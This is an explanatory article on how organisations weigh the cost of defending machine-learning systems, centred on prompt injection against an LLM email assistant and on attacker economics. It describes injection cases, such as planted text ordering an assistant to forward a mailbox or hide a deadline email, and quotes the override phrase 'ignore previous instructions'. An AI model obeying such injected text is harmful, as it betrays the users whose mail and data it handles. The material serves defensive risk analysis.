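# How organisations choose how robust their machine-learning defences must be

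## Attackers, defences and levels of protection

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine-learning systems learn from data, and of defences against them. Some defences stop the copied and automated attacks that reach everyone on the internet, but far fewer withstand an opponent who studies the defence and keeps changing the attack to get past it. An organisation that deploys a machine-learning system has to decide which of these opponents it needs to resist, and stronger protection tends to be more expensive or make the system less useful.

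Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant, built on a large language model, that reads incoming email, opens linked web pages, writes summaries and can send replies. One attacker writes a paragraph ordering any AI model that reads it to forward the user's mailbox to an outside address, pastes it onto thousands of web pages and never looks at it again. Another attacker targets this company and spends a week sending its assistant messages, watching for any effect and rewording them. A filter that recognises the copied paragraph blocks the first attack on every page at once, but it may hardly slow the second attacker, who keeps changing the wording.

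### Kinds of attack

Both attackers are using prompt injection. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines this and several other attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, as when a spammer respells words to get a message past the spam filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself, so the model is already faulty when it goes into use. In model extraction, the attacker queries a model to work out its architecture or parameters.

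A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Prompt injection is text that a language model wrongly treats as instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in a web page, email or document. Prompt injection is possible because language models take in instructions and data through the same channel. The two attacks are easy to confuse because similar wording can work for both. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intent the attacker defeats. A jailbreaking user works against the model's designer, while someone who plants an injection works against the user.

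### Static or adaptive, scalable or targeted

A static attack is fixed in advance and sent unchanged, whatever defence it meets. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the particular defence, or by learning from its responses. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) distinguishes having the means to get round a known defence from tuning those means against a system whose insides the attacker cannot see. An attacker could adapt to an email filter in the first way after reading its documentation, or in the second by observing only which emails get through.

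Whether an attack is scalable is separate from whether it is static or adaptive. The total resources needed for a scalable attack grow much more slowly than the number of targets, while a targeted attack needs separate effort for each target. (Research on image classifiers often uses "targeted" to mean an attack that forces one particular wrong label.) People confuse the two distinctions because mass attacks are often static and bespoke ones are often adaptive, but all four combinations exist.

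| | Scalable | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| **Static** | One injected paragraph, pasted onto thousands of web pages | One email that mentions the company's finance director and a real supplier, sent once |
| **Adaptive** | A template that someone perfects against a widely used model and then shares | A week of attempts on one company's assistant, each revised after the last |

The attacker who writes the email about the finance director researches the victim but not the defence. A filter that looks for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" may still miss the email, even though the attacker didn't design it to evade the filter.

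Baseline protection can fail against a static attack when people share a new template. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. One participant found a template that presents the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and 63 near-identical versions of it succeeded across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine of the models. Finding the template took trial and error, but anyone can then paste it. Those who do are running a static attack, but one that existing filters don't yet cover, so baseline protection fails until the defender updates it. Attacks that beat the more robust models were also especially likely to work on less robust ones, while the reverse did not hold, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,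 a summary by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Four levels of protection

The company can have no specific defence and rely on its ordinary controls, such as passwords and access rights. This may be sensible for an assistant that only summarises public newsletters, because a successful injection would only produce a bad summary.

Baseline protection is good enough against static and mass automated attacks, but is not claimed to stop adaptive ones. For the email assistant, it might be a classifier trained on known injections, plus an instruction to the model to disregard commands inside emails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence "an absolute bare-minimum", but it was written for researchers who propose defences and are prone to claim more than they have tested.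 A company whose only likely attackers post copied text might reasonably stop at this minimum, provided it knows that its defences may not stop adaptive attacks.

Defences at the next level above the baseline force an adaptive attacker to spend more effort but do not make the attack impossible. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. When a second language model judged each incoming email, attackers needed five to six times as many attempts as they did against text classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven defences against manipulated inputs, implies that this is not security. It argues that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds to generate instead of one. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that a defence is not truly secure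 if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day, and they contrast this with encryption that no available computer can break.

That answer is right for a researcher who wants to know whether a defence can fail at all, but the company wants to know whether anyone will bother to break it. Having to make six times as many attempts hardly hinders an attacker when each one is a free email, but it is a serious obstacle when each takes an hour of skilled work or risks exposing the attacker. A defence of this sort therefore needs a figure for how much effort it takes to break. Adaptive robustness can be checked if it is defined as protection that still holds, within a stated budget and level of access, when the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

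Classifiers, warning instructions and judging models are probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed. A deterministic defence rules out a given outcome by design. If the company removes the assistant's ability to send mail to outsiders, no injection can make it email a contract to a stranger. Because current mitigations do not offer full protection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model is exposed to untrusted input. The designers might split the work between several models with different permissions, or let the model access untrusted data only through a well-defined interface.

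The design makes the assistant less useful, and the guarantee covers only the harm that the design removes. In one contest scenario that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a fake marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An assistant that cannot send anything can still follow those instructions.

### Protection against whom?

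These levels mean little without a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that without one a security claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The threat model also determines what counts as a failure, so an attack that falls outside it may be important but does not refute the claim.

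For the email assistant, a threat model might describe an outsider who wants a copy of one contract, knows which product the company uses, can email any employee, cannot see the assistant's replies and can send a thousand messages in a week. Small changes to that description matter a great deal. If the product is on general sale, the attacker can take out a subscription, practise on it for as long as they like and send the company only the version that works. The limit of a thousand messages then no longer protects the company, because the attacker needs to send only one email.

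Attackers also differ in their access to the model. White-box attackers have the model's parameters, while black-box attackers can only send inputs and see outputs. Many real attackers fall between the two, for example because they know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call these cases gray-box. The two contests gave participants different kinds of access, which makes their figures hard to compare. Abdelnabi and colleagues told participants how the defences worked and gave feedback on every submission, but hid the assistant's output. Participants in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed saw the whole preceding conversation, the exact action they had to trigger and the agent's response to each attempt. Most real attackers would know less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

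Writing about military ciphers in 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs recommended assuming that the enemy knows how a system works. Under what is now called Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For the company, this means assuming that the attacker knows which filter it runs. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and set two conditions on anything a defender does keep secret: the defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A random marker that the software generates for each email, to show the model where untrusted text begins and ends, can meet both conditions. The inner workings of a filter meet neither, because the company cannot build a new filter overnight, and an attacker with a week to spend can learn a little about the current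 one from each message that gets through or is blocked.

Secrecy can still help a defender. In a 2026 game-theoretic analysis, Lucas Fenaux and co-authors find that knowing whether a model has a defence can sometimes be enough to damage its security, so a defender may gain by not disclosing this. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, grant that complex and partly hidden safeguards have protected users from harmful content, but object that outsiders cannot test such safeguards rigorously. Both points are compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle. Secrecy can be a useful extra obstacle, but it is a poor basis for a security claim because the company will usually not find out when attackers have learned the secret.

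### Success rates and false alarms

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed under a stated threat model. The two rates can differ widely. In the data from Dziemian and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with only 0.5% of attempts succeeding, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). A buyer who hears only the attempt rate will therefore think the product much safer than if they had heard only the scenario rate.

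An average success rate can also hide differences in how much harm each attack would do. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports a mean success rate of 57% over five injected tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A company using the agent would presumably accept frequent successes on the email task if that prevented the ransom attack.

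Any filter can reduce the attack success rate to zero by blocking everything, so that rate should be reported alongside the false positive rate, the share of legitimate messages that the filter wrongly blocks. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their classifiers to stay below 5%. Suppose the company receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day and ten malicious ones. At 5%, the filter stops 500 legitimate emails daily, and even if it catches every attack, only about one alert in fifty is real. Staff will soon learn to click past the warnings. Tuning the filter won't easily solve the problem, because a good injection can look like office mail. In one successful contest entry, a chatty note from "Nate" said his boss was shouting at him, asked for a confirmation email and promised pizza and beer.

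### What happens when the attacker may try again

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of test attacks. If each new attempt independently has a probability *p* of getting through, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, this probability passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

| Attempts | Filter blocks 99% | Filter blocks 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
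| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Someone who sends a message every ten minutes for a week makes 1,008 attempts. At least one will almost certainly get past the 99% filter, and one would probably get past a filter ten times better. If the company notices the pattern and blocks the sender after 20 failures, the chance of a breach falls to about 18%, though only until the attacker returns from a new address.

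The attacker who pasted one paragraph onto thousands of pages does not benefit from the number of copies in this way. The copies are identical, so a filter that blocks one will normally block them all. A 99% block rate can therefore be excellent against copied attacks but bad against a person who varies the wording.

The formula can overstate the danger because it assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, some goals are much harder than others, and retrying helps mainly with the easier ones. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, average success rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula predicts nearly 100%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from the system card (the safety document) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Without safeguards, attacks on a model operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8%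 of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, but the formula would already give 98% by the 20th. Safeguards reduced the figure at 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

A more serious error is to underestimate the risk from an adaptive attacker. The 1% comes from a fixed set of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to work out what to change. In jailbreak tests on frontier models by the Turin research institute AI4I (2026), static templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Attacks rewritten after a refusal accounted for nearly all the confirmed successes, usually within one or two rewrites. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that work by changing the model's prompt, and found that an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with as little as 1% for static attacks.

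## The economics of mass attacks and targeted attacks

The company with the email assistant cannot know in advance who will attack it. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in papers from 2010 to 2014 that a company can still make a good guess, because most attackers want money and many technically possible attacks would lose money. His argument predates language models, but it is the main economic case for stopping at baseline protection.

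### One attacker and two billion users

Security textbooks traditionally describe one defender facing one attacker, who tries every available attack until one works, so the defender must block them all. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts this model for high-assurance settings but objects to applying it to everyone. The internet then had about two billion users. Even if two million were criminals, users would outnumber attackers 1,000 to one, so most users could not have a persistent attacker of their own. The model also implies that people who neglect precautions will be hacked, yet most people neglect most precautions and escape regular harm.

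Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, argue that an attack that looks easy against one chosen victim can lose money when tried on many people, because the attacker must also cover the cost of the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

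### The profit condition

An attacker who wants money can only keep going if

E{G} − C > 0,

where E{G} is the average gain per attack, with failures counted as zero, and C is the average cost. The cost includes finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs a "money mule", who accepts the reversible transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. Each mule is good for one or two transactions. According to Herley, the supply of mules therefore limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does.

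In Herley's notation, a scalable attack satisfies

C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N).

The total cost of sending spam grows more slowly than the number of targets, whereas the total cost of a targeted attack, which Herley calls non-scalable, grows in proportion to that number.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares mass and targeted attacks using a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If a targeted attacker spent an hour on each victim, with that time valued at the minimum wage, $2,800 would cover only 386 people. Personal attention raised the success rate from 16% to 72% in one phishing experiment, but that is a 4.5-fold gain, while the targeted attacker reaches about 900,000 times fewer people. To compete, the targeted attacker needs victims who are worth far more than average.

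Targeted attacks require value to be concentrated in few hands and visible from outside. Wealth is concentrated, and Herley notes that fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. A targeted attacker will therefore ignore nearly everyone.

### Finding targets worth attacking

Suppose a fraction *d* of targets are worth attacking, meaning the attack would work and would earn more than it cost. The attacker cannot see which ones and has to go by outward signs, such as a company's industry or the job titles on its website. Let *T* be the success rate the attacker needs to break even. If each attempt costs $50 and each success pays $1,000, *T* is 1 in 20.

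By Bayes' theorem, when *d* is small, the chance that a target with a given sign is worth attacking is roughly

*d* × (share of good targets with the sign) ÷ (share of bad targets with the sign).

For this to reach *T*, the sign must be at least *T*/*d* times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If *d* is 1 in 10,000 and *T* is 1 in 20, Herley gets a factor of 500.

Among a million companies, 100 would then be worth attacking. If half of those 100 have the sign, only about 1,000 of the other 999,900 companies can have it too. The attacker makes 1,050 attempts and 50 of them pay, which is 1 in 21. (The formula is an approximation, and the exact factor for 1 in 20 is 526.)

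Few real tests are that good. Herley cites mammograms, which correctly flag about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy patients, so the first rate is about 14.5 times the second. The attacker can insist on a stricter sign, but then misses more of the good targets. Learning which signs work is also hard without a large collection of past victims. These problems get worse quickly as good targets become rarer. The journal version, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, estimates that when good targets are ten times rarer, the attacker is generally more than ten times worse off.

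Some evidence on software attacks fits this account. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) reports that exploit kits, the ready-made attack packages that criminals trade, were used in millions of attacks but contained at most ten exploits each. Criminals also reused the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them at scale. Attackers who tried every available weakness, as the traditional model assumes, would have used a much wider range of exploits.

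### Who can rely on baseline protection

Everyone needs protection against scalable attacks, because those reach everyone. Herley suggests neglecting non-scalable attacks where good targets are rare, look like all the others, or give access that is hard to turn into money. One example is spying on a screen from nearby. If 1 screen in 100,000 is worth spying on and the attacker needs 1 success in 20 attempts, worthwhile screens are 5,000 times rarer than the attacker needs.

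Suppose the company with the email assistant is a plumbing wholesaler whose mailbox holds invoices and delivery dates. An attacker willing to spend a week on one assistant could hardly tell the wholesaler apart from thousands of similar firms, and would find little to sell after breaking in, so baseline protection looks reasonable. By contrast, anyone can list the law firms that advertise their work on company mergers, and one leaked document could pay for months of effort. If 1 in 50 of these firms is worth attacking, *T*/*d* falls from 500 to 2.5, and a quick look at each firm's website may be enough to choose which to attack.

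A vendor that sells one assistant to thousands of companies may need adaptive robustness even if hardly any of them would need it on their own. Having few customers worth targeting is a reason to worry less about targeted attacks, but not about mass attacks. Once someone has perfected an adaptive attack on the assistant, the same attack may work on every company that uses it, including those not worth targeting individually.

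*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a similar problem for AI agents built on a shared system. A cost-conscious attacker targets the shared system only when enough agents depend on it to justify the extra difficulty. Hardening the system and making attackers easier to identify both raise that threshold.

Defenders can also make attacks less profitable. Herley suggests creating decoys, such as fake bank accounts that only waste an attacker's time. These lower the density of good targets without making any real account harder to break into.

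### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley's argument covers only attackers who seek money. A state that wants one ministry's correspondence has no break-even rate in dollars, and neither does a saboteur. Some attacks are driven mainly by curiosity; *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, as an example. The old model of one defender and one persistent attacker is about right for an opponent who will spend almost any amount. Herley also says that the defender cannot neglect any defence if an asset is infinitely valuable or an attack costs nothing.

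Such attackers may be rare and still cause most of the worst outcomes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that costs steer ordinary criminals towards easier targets but do little to deter a state preparing to disrupt a financial system. Past incidents were mostly criminal and did no lasting damage, so even a large number of them is a poor guide to that danger. This result comes from a model, so it cannot show how many such attackers exist, but it does mean that a bank or a power company cannot infer from a decade without serious incidents that baseline protection is enough.

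### When effort per target becomes cheap

The argument also depends on targeted attacks being expensive. Herley counts spear phishing (fraudulent email tailored to its recipient) as non-scalable because someone has to research each victim. An AI agent can now do much of that research. The table repeats the earlier example at lower costs, still assuming that a successful attack earns $1,000 and that 1 target in 10,000 is worth attacking.

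| Cost of one attempt | Success rate needed (*T*) | How many times more common the sign must be (*T*/*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 20 | 500 |
| $5 | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 50 cents | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 10 cents | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

A sign as informative as a mammogram is useless to the attacker when an attack costs $50, but more than sufficient when it costs 50 cents. At ten cents, the attacker needs no sign and can send everyone a tailored attack. The change is larger than the table shows, because *d* rises as costs fall. For example, a victim who would yield $20 is worth attacking at 50 cents but not at $50.

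Language models have made targeted phishing cheaper. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that researching a person and writing a tailored email took about 34 minutes by hand, whereas an automated tool did it for about four cents. In a test on 101 volunteers, 54% of those who received the tool's emails clicked the link. The click rate was the same for emails written by human experts and 12% for ordinary spam.

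Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful phish pays $136. An email that takes 34 minutes of work costs about $20 at the average US wage, so one in seven would have to succeed to break even. If an email costs five cents, including one cent for the sending address, one in 2,700 is enough. They leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money and acknowledge that their profit estimates are probably too high as a result. Herley considered this step the bottleneck, and cheaper emails do not increase the supply of money mules.

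AI may make some of the later steps cheaper too. Romance-baiting scams, in which the scammer builds a relationship before asking for money, depend on workers who each keep up dozens of conversations. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) compared a language-model agent with human operators in a controlled version of this task. Participants complied with the agent's requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators' requests.

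Xiao, Killian and colleagues simulated whole attacks, from search to payout, on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. In October 2025 they ran an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 contracts with no known flaws, at an average cost of $1.22 a run. It found two exploitable flaws, worth $1,847 each on average, so attacking every contract made a net profit of $109 per exploit. In Herley's terms, the agent had to succeed about once in 1,500 attempts to break even, and it succeeded once in 1,425.

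The researchers had, however, selected the list from 9.4 million contracts, keeping only those that met several conditions, including published source code and at least $1,000 of funds available for trading. Running the agent on all 9.4 million would have cost about $11.5 million. Blockchains also make an attacker's work unusually easy, since anyone can see how much a contract holds and a successful exploit delivers the money at once. A company's mailbox is harder to value from outside, and its contents are harder to sell.

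Obscurity is also becoming a weaker defence. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with ten million, but not 1,000 times less, so human attackers concentrated on popular software. In their 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues had a language model examine 200 little-used browser extensions for $270, and it found three serious flaws. They judged that this would not yet be profitable, but expected it to become so as models got cheaper. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise warns that AI agents make it worthwhile to attack small and poorly maintained systems. A company that builds its own assistant should therefore not assume the assistant is safe because no one else uses it.

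### Layers of defence against many attempts

Cheaper attacks also mean more attempts on each target. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, calculates how far extra layers of defence can make up for this. If an attack has to pass *k* independent layers, each of which fails with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts becomes

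1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*.

If each layer of defence lets through one attack in ten, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a breach against three layers and a 0.1% chance against six. Each added layer offsets a tenfold increase in attempts.

Lohn also considers an attacker who learns, so that after getting past a layer once, they can get past it every time. The expected number of attempts is then only *k*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For the six layers above, that is 54 attempts, compared with about a million for an attacker who learns nothing. Adding a layer still helps, but it raises the expected number of attempts by only nine.

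The defender's best hope is then to detect the attack before it succeeds. Suppose the company detects 5% of attempts and repairs all its layers whenever it does. One learning attacker has about a 6% chance of getting through the six layers undetected, and if ten attackers try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 48%. Raising the detection rate to 10% cuts the single attacker's chance to 0.3%. Lohn calculates that, at a 5% detection rate, 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break would keep the chance of a breach by any of 100,000 such attackers below 5%.

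Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI systems. The first is that layers fail independently, which may not hold because two classifiers trained on the same known injections will tend to miss the same emails. A classifier and a restriction on where the assistant can send mail would be closer to independent. The second is that the defender has a chance to detect every attempt. The company would not have that chance if the attacker practised on a purchased copy.

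*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) is less optimistic about spending more on defence. In its model, attackers direct their own AI at the existing defences, so each unit of defensive investment buys less protection, and this reduction grows as the defender invests more. It also argues, more informally, that organisations will spend too much on private defences, which partly move attackers on to someone else, and too little on comparing warning signs across organisations. For example, a vendor that sees fifty variants of an odd email across its customers can recognise an attacker at work, while a wholesaler would learn little from the one it received.

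## Cost-benefit models for buying robustness

Knowing which attacks would be profitable helps a company predict what it will face, but it still has to decide how much money and accuracy to give up to stop them. A robust model, meaning one that attackers cannot easily subvert, usually costs more to train and makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Those mistakes harm the company even when nobody attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) therefore argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should put accuracy first and manage the risk of attack by other means.

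### The break-even condition

Their argument starts by comparing an ordinary classifier with a robust one. For the email assistant, this could be the filter that decides which messages the assistant may read. The comparison needs six quantities:

- *A*, the accuracy of the ordinary model
- *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks
- *z*, the accuracy lost by making the model robust
- *cₙ*, the cost of an ordinary error
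- *cₐ*, the cost of an error that an attacker causes
- *D*, the added cost of robustness per prediction

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Its average cost per prediction is then

*cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *cₐp*.

The robust model makes more ordinary errors, but attacks on it succeed only as often as it errs, so its cost is

*cₙ*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *cₐp*(1 − *A* + *z*) + *D*.

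Subtracting one from the other, the robust model is cheaper when

*cₐp*(*A* − *z*) > *cₙ*(1 − *p*)*z* + *D*.

The left side is the loss from attacks that the robust model prevents. The right side is the cost of its extra mistakes plus the added cost of running or training it. (The paper's own equation with *D* subtracts the robust model's attack losses instead of adding them, which would turn successful attacks into savings. The break-even formula that follows it fits a plus sign.)

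In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, both kinds of error cost the same and *D* is zero. The condition then reduces to *z* < *pA*, so the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. At that limit, out of 10,000 inputs, it stops about 94 of the 100 attacks and makes about 94 extra errors on the other 9,900.

The answer changes greatly if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the robust model can lose before the ordinary model becomes the better choice.

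| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attacks cost 10 times as much | Attacks cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

Nobody would deploy a filter that is right 47% of the time, and the comparison leaves out the option of using no classifier. The 48 points show only that, at such stakes, lost accuracy is unlikely to be a good reason to reject robustness. Raff and colleagues agree that equal costs are unrealistic. If a bank approves a loan by mistake, the customer may repay it or a court may compel them to, whereas a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad.

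The added cost *D* matters most to users who make few predictions. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training an ordinary model at up to $100,000, and say that a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Suppose the extra training costs $1 million, the robust model loses 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the other figures match the paper's example. If the model makes 100 million predictions, the training adds one cent to each, and robustness is worth buying once an error costs more than $2.22. If it makes only one million, that threshold rises to $222. A vendor can therefore justify robust training that none of its customers could afford alone. For a company that rents a language model and trains nothing, *D* is mainly the price of extra checks on each request.

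### Two kinds of attacker

The condition uses a single *p* and a single *cₐ*, which treats all attacks as alike. Suppose instead, with invented figures, that a million requests include 1,000 static attacks that would cost $10 each and ten adaptive attacks that would cost $10,000 each. The company can buy a filter that stops 99% of the static attacks and 5% of the adaptive ones. Or it can redesign the assistant to remove most of the assistant's possible harmful actions, which stops all the static attacks and 95% of the adaptive ones.

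| Cost of each adaptive attack | Filter saves | Redesign saves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $14,900 | $105,000 | $90,100 |
| $100 | $9,950 | $10,950 | $1,000 |

When adaptive attacks are expensive, the company should choose the redesign unless it costs at least $90,100 (about nine cents a request) more than the filter. When they cost only $100 each, the redesign is worth a tenth of a cent more per request, which almost any inconvenience to staff would outweigh.

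The company would see little sign of this in the overall attack success rate. The filter blocks 98.1% of all attacks and the redesign blocks 99.95%, so both look excellent, but nearly all the difference in value between them comes from ten requests in a million.

Blocking legitimate requests can also reverse the decision. If each wrongly blocked request costs $1, the filter is worth having only if it blocks fewer than 1.5% of legitimate requests, even in the case where it saves $14,900. The 5% ceiling that Abdelnabi and colleagues set for their classifiers would be too high for this company.

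### Which attacks call for a robust model

Raff and colleagues apply their model to nine combinations of attack and access. Their "inversion" category covers attempts to extract information about a model or its training data.

| | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning** | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| **Inversion and model stealing** | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
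| **Evasion** | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means that a company can greatly reduce the risk with existing techniques other than a robust model. "Impractical" means that the attack would cost too much because the attacker would need so much information. Raff and colleagues put *p* near zero for poisoning and for every white-box attack, and at low or medium for the rest. These values are their judgements about an average company, not measurements.

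One argument for dismissing white-box attacks is that an attacker with that much access usually has an easier option. For example, editing a patient's medical record is a simpler way to change the diagnosis than computing a misleading scan. This argument is convincing when the attacker has to break in to get the access, but less so for a system built on an open-weight model, because the developer has already published the parameters.

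For the attacks that remain, Raff and colleagues recommend changing the system around the model:

- **Restricting access.** A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone can query the model, or add hand-written rules that limit when it makes a prediction.
- **Signing data.** A cryptographic signature on each training example and its label reveals any later tampering, and the company can then return to an earlier version.
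- **Auditing predictions.** Experts check a random sample of the model's outputs, which puts a probable upper limit on *p*.
- **Retraining.** An attack that someone has tuned against one version of the model may fail against the next.

Against inversion, they also recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise so that outputs reveal little about any one person's data.

Changing the process around a model can be better than making the model more robust. In one case, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that the office could have registered people in person and issued them cryptographic keys, which would have made the face recognition model's weakness much less important.

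Auditing and retraining are weaker against rare adaptive attackers. If auditors check *n* random predictions and find no attacks, they can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. A sample of 3,000 is enough to show that attacks make up less than 0.1% of inputs. To rule out the invented example's rate of ten adaptive attacks per million inputs, auditors would have to check 300,000 predictions and recognise every attack they saw. Raff and colleagues suggest retraining every quarter, but an attacker who can break the email assistant in a week has plenty of time between updates.

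Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases, mostly from a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the non-profit MITRE, and found robust models most useful in two situations. In the first, a security breach has already given attackers the model or its data, as could have happened when a face recognition service left its code and training data open to anyone online. In the second, a company ships the model to users, who can take it apart, as researchers did with the antivirus product Cylance. They worked out which strings of text its whitelist associated with harmless software, and found that malware containing those strings could pass as safe.

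The paper's title is more sweeping than its advice. Raff and colleagues also recommend robustness work for banks, governments and their suppliers, and companies whose models go into other firms' products. They argue that everyone else should plan for it in the long term, because attackers will turn to the model once other weaknesses are harder to exploit.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

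A company rarely knows *p*, and the defence it chooses can change it. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model an attacker who knows how well a system is defended and decides how many attempts to make. Each attempt costs the attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, and a breach is worth *G*. The attacker makes more attempts until another one would cost more than it adds to the expected gain. The table applies their formulas to a breach that is worth ten times the cost of an attempt. (The attempts are averages, so they need not be whole numbers.)

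| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts made | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 86% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 38% |
| 9.5% | 0 | 0% |

A company that cuts an attacker's success rate per attempt from 75% to 24% draws almost twice as many attempts. If the attacker had kept to the original 1.9 attempts, the chance of a breach would have fallen to about 40%, but with the extra attempts it falls only to 63%. A calculation with a fixed *p* therefore overstates the value of a partial improvement in defences.

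The attacker gives up when the success rate falls to about 9.5%, because even a first attempt is then unprofitable. Ebel and Mitra call the spending needed to reach that point the price of deterrence. The threshold is roughly *c*/*G*, so if AI made attempts 100 times cheaper, the company would have to reduce the success rate to about 0.1%. Static attackers do not give up when the success rate falls, so a company can estimate their share of inputs from past traffic.

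When attacks are very cheap, repairing damage faster may be a better investment than preventing more breaches. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can invest only in finding weaknesses with one who can also pay for faster repair. At the lowest attack cost in the paper, the second defender does best by putting all additional investment into repair. Expected time in a compromised state falls from 0.79 to 0.30 and total cost from 6.57 to 4.10, in the model's units. Faster repair also makes an attack less rewarding, so the attacker invests less in attacking.

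### Robust models that do not stop attacks

The break-even condition assumes that the robust model stops a share *A* − *z* of attacks, or 94% at the limit in the paper's example. (In words, Raff and colleagues assume that it stops all of them, which would raise that limit only from 0.95 to 1.01 points.) If the true share is *e*, the condition becomes

*cₐpe* > *cₙ*(1 − *p*)*z* + *D*.

If *e* is 10% and the other figures are unchanged, the robust model can lose only 0.1 points of accuracy. A buyer therefore needs *e* measured against adaptive attacks rather than on a fixed test set.

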